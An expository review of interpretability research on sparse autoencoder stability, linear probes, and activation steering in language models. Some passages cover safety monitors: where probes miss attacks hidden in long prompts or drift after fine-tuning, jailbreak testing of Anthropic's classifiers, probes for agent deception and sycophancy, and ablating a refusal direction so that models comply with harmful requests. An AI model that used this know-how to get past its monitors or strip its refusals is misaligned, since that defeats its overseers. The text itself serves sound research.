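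For their tests on Gemma 2 2B, they trained autoencoders with some parts held at random values:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training.
- In the frozen-encoder version, a random vector determines which activations excite each latent, and training can adjust only the threshold and the direction the latent contributes.
- In the soft-frozen version, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

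The soft-frozen version came close to full training. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for full training, and in one design it accounted for 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It also matched full training on a test of editing the model's factual answers. The fully frozen versions accounted for much less of the variance, 58% and 60%, and only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents had label scores above 0.7. But frozen random directions matched full training on one test, which uses the single best latent to classify a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a given concept by chance.

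The soft-frozen version is only loosely random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen latents could therefore learn a great deal, and their encoders were entirely unconstrained. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the usual scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, but it doesn't show that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

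### Different seeds and different sizes

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If the data and training method determined which latents an autoencoder learns, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

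Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two runs. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had excellent labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.1.

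Autoencoders can reconstruct well with much less training data than their latents need to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in it. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Their proof that dictionaries converge as data increase relies on the disputed assumption that all the best solutions contain the same latents.

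Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The larger one had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations especially badly where that phrase occurred. Adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so the original had missed some information entirely.

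The latents in large dictionaries can also be broken down into components. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder using the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary as the data points. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the components' labels, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

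This result is better evidence that latents can be divided than that they divide into any particular list of parts. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its units depend on its size and sparsity. A network could also have a separate Einstein direction that resembles its scientist direction because the two concepts have similar uses. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task.

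### How much consistency is available

Song and colleagues reply that researchers should respond to instability by measuring and improving consistency rather than giving up on it. Their measure pairs the latents of two runs and averages the similarity of the pairs. After tuning, TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M scored 0.80 on this measure. Frequent latents matched best, with an average similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. Pairs with similar directions also had similar labels.

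Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 indicates what is possible, not what researchers usually get. It is also an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents in common, so the two figures aren't comparable. Song and colleagues find TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU design, while Paulo and Belrose find the reverse. This may be partly because the standard autoencoders in Song and colleagues' experiment had many rarely active latents, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary.

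Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the most detailed evidence about individual latents. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and recorded how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. When they extended training to 10 billion tokens, about 8% were still unstable. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction, and labels for the unstable ones more often involved word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

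Recurrence across seeds also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which labels had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still score well, but the share of latents that recurred fell sharply. A latent that recurs across seeds is therefore much less likely to be an accident of one training run.

A feature that appears in every run could still be a mistake. In the example of *a* and *b*, training favors merging them whatever the seed, and the same goes for absorption. Disagreement between runs doesn't prove error either. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders with twice as many latents as there were true features matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77. Because there were extra latents, different runs learned different good approximations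 to the same features.

### Features that are not single directions

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from looking for directions when the network represents a concept in another way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calculations with days and months.

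A circle needs two dimensions. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the day at angle θ is

$$x = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$$

Because latent activations can't be negative, an autoencoder that follows these axes needs four latents, pointing along *u*, −*u*, *v* and −*v*. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, starting at *u*, its average sparsity penalty is about 1.27. With seven latents that each point at one day, the penalty is exactly 1, so training favours one latent per day if the autoencoder has enough latents. Every label would be accurate, but a researcher who read them one at a time would miss the circle, which shows up only in the angles between the seven directions.

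Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, find similar curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, ages and temperatures. They distinguish two clean ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, with the same group active at every point, or many latents can each cover a short stretch. In practice they find a mixture, in which some stretches have several redundant latents and others are divided more finely than necessary.

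They suggest this explains some of the instability across seeds, because many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. This fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, whose unstable latents seldom recurred individually but together occupied much the same subspace in every run. In a simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane and 80 elsewhere. The 80 recurred almost perfectly, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that other mechanisms may contribute in real models. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space, so finding it narrows the search only modestly.

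### The strongest description that survives

Descriptions are best supported for latents that recur across seeds and whose labels remain accurate when tested on closely related passages as well as random ones. For such a latent, a researcher can say that, on text like the sample, the layer's activations usually have a component along a particular direction when the labelled property is present, and rarely when it is absent. If no similar latent appears in a randomised copy of the network, the researcher can add that the network acquired this pattern in training. If individual latents change from run to run but the subspace they span does not, the researcher can make the same kind of claim about the subspace.

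One claim of this kind is that Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer has a direction that marks mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. No amount of this evidence can establish the stronger claim that the bridge is one of the units in which the model computes, because a latent that merged two separate features could pass all the same tests.

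## What features and probes can predict

A direction can be useful for prediction even if it isn't one of the model's own units. If activity along a direction rises whenever someone asks for help with a crime, a company could use that direction to flag such requests, whatever the model does with it. To find a suitable direction, researchers can search the latents in an autoencoder's dictionary or train a probe, which finds a direction for a chosen property from labelled examples.

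### What a probe's accuracy shows

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the standard version. A researcher runs the model on examples labelled $y = 1$ if they have the property and $y = 0$ if they don't, and records an activation vector $x$ for each. The probe turns $x$ into a probability,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

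and training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum \left[\, y \ln p(x) + (1 - y) \ln(1 - p(x)) \,\right]$$

The model's own weights stay as they were.

If the probe then classifies 95% of new examples correctly, the researcher can say that these activations contain the property and that a weighted sum is enough to read it, at least on data of this kind. A model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information that the full input lacks, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The probe shows that the information is easy to read, but not that the network reads it, since a probe would do equally well on the imaginary networks A and B.

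Probes must also be tested on new examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe trained on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, with 4,096 activations per prompt. With so many adjustable weights, a linear classifier can separate 48 points under almost any labelling, so a perfect score on those same prompts is weak evidence. As a check, the researchers trained "null probes" of the same design on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology.

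### Control tasks

A probe can still use some shortcuts on new examples. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could tag new sentences well by memorising each word's usual tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this memorisation with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

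| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the second probe could have learned almost any tagging scheme, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but linear probes were more selective on the second layer.

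Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always labels "love" as a noun or always as a verb, while the correct tag in real text depends on context, so memorising helps more on the control task than on real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked the least selective of those tested, contrary to the paper's other results. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers.

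Researchers now often design the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models tested.

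### Why the best classifier can point the wrong way

Suppose a model represents truth along a direction *t* and the familiarity of the topic along a direction *f*, so that

$$x = y\,t + z\,f, \qquad t = (1, 0), \quad f = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Here *y* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *z* is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whether or not the statement is true. Activity along *t* is $y + 0.6z$, because familiarity also affects it, and its sign is wrong a third of the time. The direction $w = (0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to *f*. Activity along *w* is $0.8y$, whose sign is always right, so training favours *w*. But *w* is 37 degrees away from *t*, the direction along which the activations vary with truth. Since $w = 1.25t - 0.75f$, adding *w* to the activations would make the statement seem truer and the topic seem less familiar.

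A simpler method recovers *t*. Averaging over many statements cancels the contribution of familiarity, so the average for true statements minus the average for false ones points along *t*:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the direction learned by an ordinary probe with the difference between a model's average activations for true and false statements. They trained both on statements about cities, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and found very similar accuracy on statements about Spanish words. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages scored 0.77.

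The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The opposite mismatch also occurred. A direction that separated probable from improbable text classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but it scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. That result is less surprising because the true Spanish statements used in the test were also more probable than the false ones.

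More recent work confirms that the best direction for classifying can differ from the best direction for steering, but which method works better for each task depends on the behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found the same pattern as Marks and Tegmark for deception and for high-stakes situations. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the ordinary probe steered better and the difference of averages detected better. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

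### Autoencoder latents as probes

If latents correspond to concepts, a few of them should make a good probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

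Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether having autoencoder probes available improves test results when a practitioner chooses the best method on validation data. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever method had more chances to get a lucky score. Adding autoencoder probes didn't improve results, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. They also didn't beat ordinary probes when some training labels were wrong.

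How often autoencoder probes beat the baselines depended heavily on which baselines were used. They won on 2.2% of datasets when every method used only the last token. Pooling latents across the whole passage raised this to 19.6% against last-token baselines, but only to 8.7% against baselines that also pooled.

Autoencoder probes often generalised worse than logistic regression to altered test data too. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. In another task, which involved distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from a person's, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation scored 0.82. The ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop. The latent predicted the labels in that dataset, but there is no reason to expect it to work on text trimmed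 differently.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that these tests concern concepts chosen in advance. They don't find the poor results surprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. A dictionary's advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody has labelled, such as themes that predict which headlines attract readers. It is reasonable to use dictionaries to find new concepts rather than to detect known ones, but a theme found this way still has to be tested on new headlines.

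### Do "reasoning" latents track reasoning?

Several groups have searched for reasoning latents by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and keeping the latents whose activity differs most. But worked solutions also contain words like "wait" and "therefore" more often than ordinary text does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents respond to the reasoning or to the words. They collected the top 100 latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary web text.

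Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the combination. That count is generous, since a latent counted if its activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under any one of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, between 23% and 66% of latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine 248 of the latents that had not responded. For each latent, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what it detected and looked for counterexamples to its link with reasoning. It wrote passages without reasoning that pushed the latent above half its maximum activation, and reworded real reasoning so that activation fell below 5% of the maximum. After up to ten rounds per latent, it classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to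 openings such as "Let's break down".

This test is demanding, because a ten-round search will turn up exceptions to most useful predictors. The study also used the same language model to propose the explanations, write the counterexamples and judge the results. The latents still separate the original datasets, by roughly 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations on average. But calling them reasoning latents would lead someone to expect the wrong thing when text contains reasoning without its usual phrasing, or the phrasing without the reasoning. The study doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many latents.

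The researchers' explanation is that sparsity favours simple cues. If a dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty shrinks each coordinate $h_i$ of an activation vector to

$$z_i = \text{sign}(h_i)\,\max(|h_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

With λ = 0.2, the penalty shrinks a cue of strength 0.5 to 0.4. Reasoning is worded in many ways, so suppose it contributes variation of total size 1 spread over 400 directions. Each coordinate is then typically about 0.05, and the penalty removes almost all of this variation.

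Ma and colleagues also amplified three latents in Gemma 3 12B and concluded that this had little effect. However, their results include a large drop on GPQA (a set of hard science questions), from 37.9% to 13.6%, which may reflect general damage to the model.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Like a label for a rare latent, an accurate probe can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of dangerous requests but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

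$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 8.7%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

A probe's probabilities also need to be corrected for the base rate in deployment, because researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose such a probe gives a request a 90% chance of being dangerous. The odds are 9 to 1 in the balanced data, but if 1 in 1,000 requests in deployment is dangerous, they fall to 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

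A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a low false-alarm rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

An alarm that is right 8.7% of the time can still be useful if it triggers a second check instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations and used over 40 times less computation than an earlier classifier that read everything. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single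 jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Probes are attractive for the first stage because they need so little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations generalised to real ones and performed about as well as medium-sized language models, using roughly a millionth of the computation. In the paper's tests at a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55%.

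### Prediction without a causal story

A probe can be a reliable monitor even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm without causing it. If a probe makes few errors on a random sample of requests, it will probably make few on further requests from the same source, whatever causes the model's behaviour. The sample must be held out from training and free of near-copies of the training examples.

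A probe needs a separate test on requests from a new source. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn and tested probes trained on the other 28. The best design averaged 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Trusting a probe beyond every source tested requires assuming that something stays the same, and that assumption may have to be causal.

A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. Google DeepMind found this while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which it has since deployed in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that one probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts, because it took a weighted average over the whole prompt, which diluted the signal. Training on long prompts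 cut the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. Another design, which took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% after training on short prompts alone.

Probes can also become less accurate when the model changes, not just when the requests do. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating two models. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm, but after fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the tests. The information was mostly still in the activations but encoded differently. In a targeted set of repairs, realigning the new activations with the old ones fixed all 111 degraded cases without new labels.

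Calibration, the last check, means confirming that the probe's probabilities and false-alarm rate are right in the setting where it will operate. Gao set thresholds for AI agents that should have given 10% false alarms, and got 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Another probe in the same test had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5%. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance, and so treats the test as too small.)

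False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks one task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, ten checks give

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Certifying a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless tasks. If a team sets its threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless tasks, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the team needs 59 tasks. It needs 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten checks of the same task count as only one.

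## Whether a feature that steers behaviour is one the model uses

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction *d* to its activation vector *x*, at a chosen layer and chosen tokens:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations. If this changes the output much more than adding random vectors of the same length does, they can conclude that the edit, at that strength, affects behaviour on similar inputs. They usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

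In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why Gemma 2 2B answers some questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs but declines others. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They searched a set of published autoencoders for latents that fire on one group but not the other, across all four types of entity. When they steered with the best unknown-entity latent, the chat version of the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous player. They concluded that such latents are causally relevant to whether the model declines.

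The steering experiments used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation vector being edited. Edits that large can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't use on ordinary text. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*a* − 50), where *a* is activity along the direction, and the model declines whenever this neuron fires. If *a* never exceeds 32 on ordinary text, the neuron never fires there. Steering that raises *a* to 118 makes the neuron fire and the model decline, even though this neuron never causes the model to decline on ordinary text.

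### Four claims and three ratios

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, deal with this by setting features to values they take on real inputs, which they call the natural range. They distinguish four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature tracks a concept | It separates the two kinds of input on new examples |
| Control | Editing the feature changes a behaviour | Steering, with the value reached compared with the natural range |
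| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal or downstream rescue |

The last two claims need pairs of prompts. The target prompt $c_1$ tends to produce the behaviour and the comparison prompt $c_0$ doesn't. Write $z_1$ and $z_0$ for the feature's values on them, and $B_{ij}$ for the average behaviour on prompt $c_i$ with the feature set to $z_j$. For example, $B_{01}$ is the behaviour on comparison prompts given the target's value. The natural contrast is the average difference with no editing:

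$$\Delta = B_{11} - B_{00}$$

In installation, researchers copy the target's value into the comparison prompt and measure how much of the contrast appears. In removal, they copy the comparison's value into the target prompt and measure how much disappears:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B_{01} - B_{00}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{11} - B_{10}}{\Delta}$$

In downstream rescue, they edit an earlier part of the network so that both the feature and the behaviour change on the target prompt. They then restore the feature to $z_1$ while leaving the earlier edit in place. With $B_{\text{edit}}$ for the average behaviour after the earlier edit and $B_{\text{restored}}$ for the average after restoration,

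$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{B_{\text{restored}} - B_{\text{edit}}}{B_{11} - B_{\text{edit}}}$$

Che and Li call $\rho_{\text{install}}$ the sufficiency strength, and the larger of the other two ratios the use strength.

Their clearest positive case is subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Earlier research had linked 147 autoencoder latents in six layers to this behaviour. Che and Li tested them on new nouns, because the published test set reused the nouns researchers had used to choose the latents. They measured the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's score, which averaged −3.21 after plural subjects and 4.10 after singular ones, a difference of 7.32.

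Installing the singular values after plural subjects raised the average to 3.71, a change of 95% of the contrast. Removing them after singular subjects lowered it to −2.85, also a change of 95%. In the rescue test, editing the model's input embeddings lowered the singular average from 4.10 to 2.89, and restoring the latents raised it to 3.95, recovering 88% of the drop.

Part of this success comes from copying so much. If researchers copied every activation, all the ratios would be 1 and they would have learned nothing. As a control, random sets of the same number of latents, with similar firing rates, moved the score by only 0.28 to 0.65.

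### The entity latents at natural values

Che and Li first confirmed the published evidence for the entity latents. On held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at strength 400 raised abstention, meaning replies that give no substantive answer, from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. (Ferrando and colleagues had detected refusals by matching stock phrases, a rule that would have put the second figure at 92%.)

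They then set the same latent to chosen values, at the last token of the entity's name only, on 400 new questions:

| Edit | Latent's value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| High end of the natural range | about 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the published steering | about 117 | 49.0% |

Without editing, the latent never exceeded 31.7 on these questions. Moving it to the high end of its natural range added 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value added 12 points, less than the published steering did, probably because that method also edits the tokens after the name. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether writing natural values at all of those tokens would have a larger effect.

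The natural edit raised the latent by about 11 units, and the extreme edit raised it by about 112. The extreme edit had an effect of 12 points, so if every unit had the same effect, the natural edit would have an effect of 1.1 points, close to the observed 1.5. These results therefore aren't evidence of a hidden threshold like the one in the ReLU example. A simpler explanation is that the latent has a weak effect and varies too little on real questions for that effect to matter much.

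The interchange results also suggest a small role. In 148 matched pairs, the model abstained on 58% of questions about unknown entities and 30% of those about known ones. Installing natural values transferred 0.12 of this contrast for the unknown-entity latent and 0.05 for the known-entity latent. Removing them eliminated 0.07 and 0.20 of it, respectively. All four intervals include zero, but they are wide, with upper limits of 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent. Neither latent is likely to account for most of the contrast alone, but one of them could account for a third of it. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on these latents, so their use strength could be higher than the removal figures.

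Matched pairs of different entities differ in more than familiarity, so a second experiment named the same entity in two ways, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one, and the known-entity latent was more active. Copying the layer's whole activation vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The vector therefore contained the information that helps the model answer, but the known-entity latent didn't carry it.

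### When sufficiency and use come apart

A single latent can miss a concept that the network represents in some other way, so Che and Li also tested directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed these directions by subtracting the average activations for known entities from those for unknown ones.

| Representation | Installed | Removed | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 147 latents | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
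| Llama, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

Adding the direction in Llama is nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it has hardly any effect. In Gemma, removing the direction has a considerable effect, while adding it does little.

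Two imaginary networks show how each pattern could arise. Each has two signals, both on for unknown entities and both off for known ones. The first network abstains if *either* signal is on. Installing one signal on a known entity makes the network abstain, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 1, but removing one on an unknown entity changes nothing, so $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ is 0. The second network abstains only if *both* signals are on, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 0 and $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ is 1.

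The first network does respond to the signal that failed the removal test, so Che and Li include rescue in their definition of use. If an earlier edit switches off both signals, restoring one brings abstention back in full. But rescue in the Llama model recovered only 0.26 of the effect, so spare signals don't obviously explain the whole pattern. Later layers may also compensate for a removal. A low use strength is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, though a high one is reasonably good evidence of use.

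### How researchers write a value into the model

Several different edits satisfy the instruction "Set the latent to 15.5". Adding one unit of a latent's decoder direction *d* changes its reading by *w · d*, where *w* is its encoder vector. For the unknown-entity latent, *w · d* is about 0.28, so raising the reading by 1 takes about 3.5 units of *d*.

Take *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *d* = (1, 0), and suppose we want to raise the latent by 1. We could:

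- add *d* once, so that the activations change by (1, 0) and the reading rises by only 0.6;
- add enough *d* to raise the reading by exactly 1, which takes (1.67, 0);
- add (0.6, 0.8), which also raises the reading by exactly 1.

If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, these edits change its input by 1, 1.67 and 0.6. The next layer receives only the activations, not the autoencoder's reading.

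In the agreement experiment, the figures above come from adding each latent's *d* in proportion to the requested change, the first edit on the list. Che and Li also solved for edits that made the autoencoder's readings match the requested values almost exactly. With those edits, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal barely changed. Both methods gave the right verb preference in about 99% of pairs, so a test that recorded only which verb won would not have shown the difference.

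The effect of steering also depends on which tokens and layers are changed. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value for refusals, at one layer and token of Gemma, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts, so values that occur naturally can have large effects. Setting it to zero at that layer and token lowered refusals by only 5 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

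Even a high ratio leaves some doubt about the mechanism. Installation combines a value from one prompt with activations from another, and perhaps no real prompt produces that combination. Editing part of the activations can also activate a normally dormant pathway. A ratio describes one representation, written in one way at particular places. It is also an average, so opposite errors can cancel.

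### One refusal direction or many

The best-known steering claim is about refusing harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a direction in chat models' activations is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it at every layer and token made the models comply with harmful instructions they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

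Later evidence suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues derived 11 directions from different kinds of prompt that a model should or does decline, including hate speech, requests for abilities it lacks and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. But steering with any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and wrongly refusing benign ones. The choice of direction changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

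Removing the safety direction gave a different result from steering with it. When Joad and colleagues removed it, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. The direction may be necessary for safety refusals but not for refusal in general. Joad and colleagues present their interventions as tests of relevance and don't claim to have established causal mediation.

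Different directions can have the same effect. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, then (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both add 0.6 per unit of strength, although they point 106 degrees apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of equivalence for five traits in two models, and concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a steering vector represents a particular concept. A company that only wants more refusals can use any of these vectors, since they all steer reliably, but finding out which one the model uses requires other evidence.

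### Detection and control

Marks and Tegmark's comparison of a probe with a difference of averages left open the possibility that the better steering direction simply disturbed the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They also tested a whole series of directions between the two extremes:

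$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

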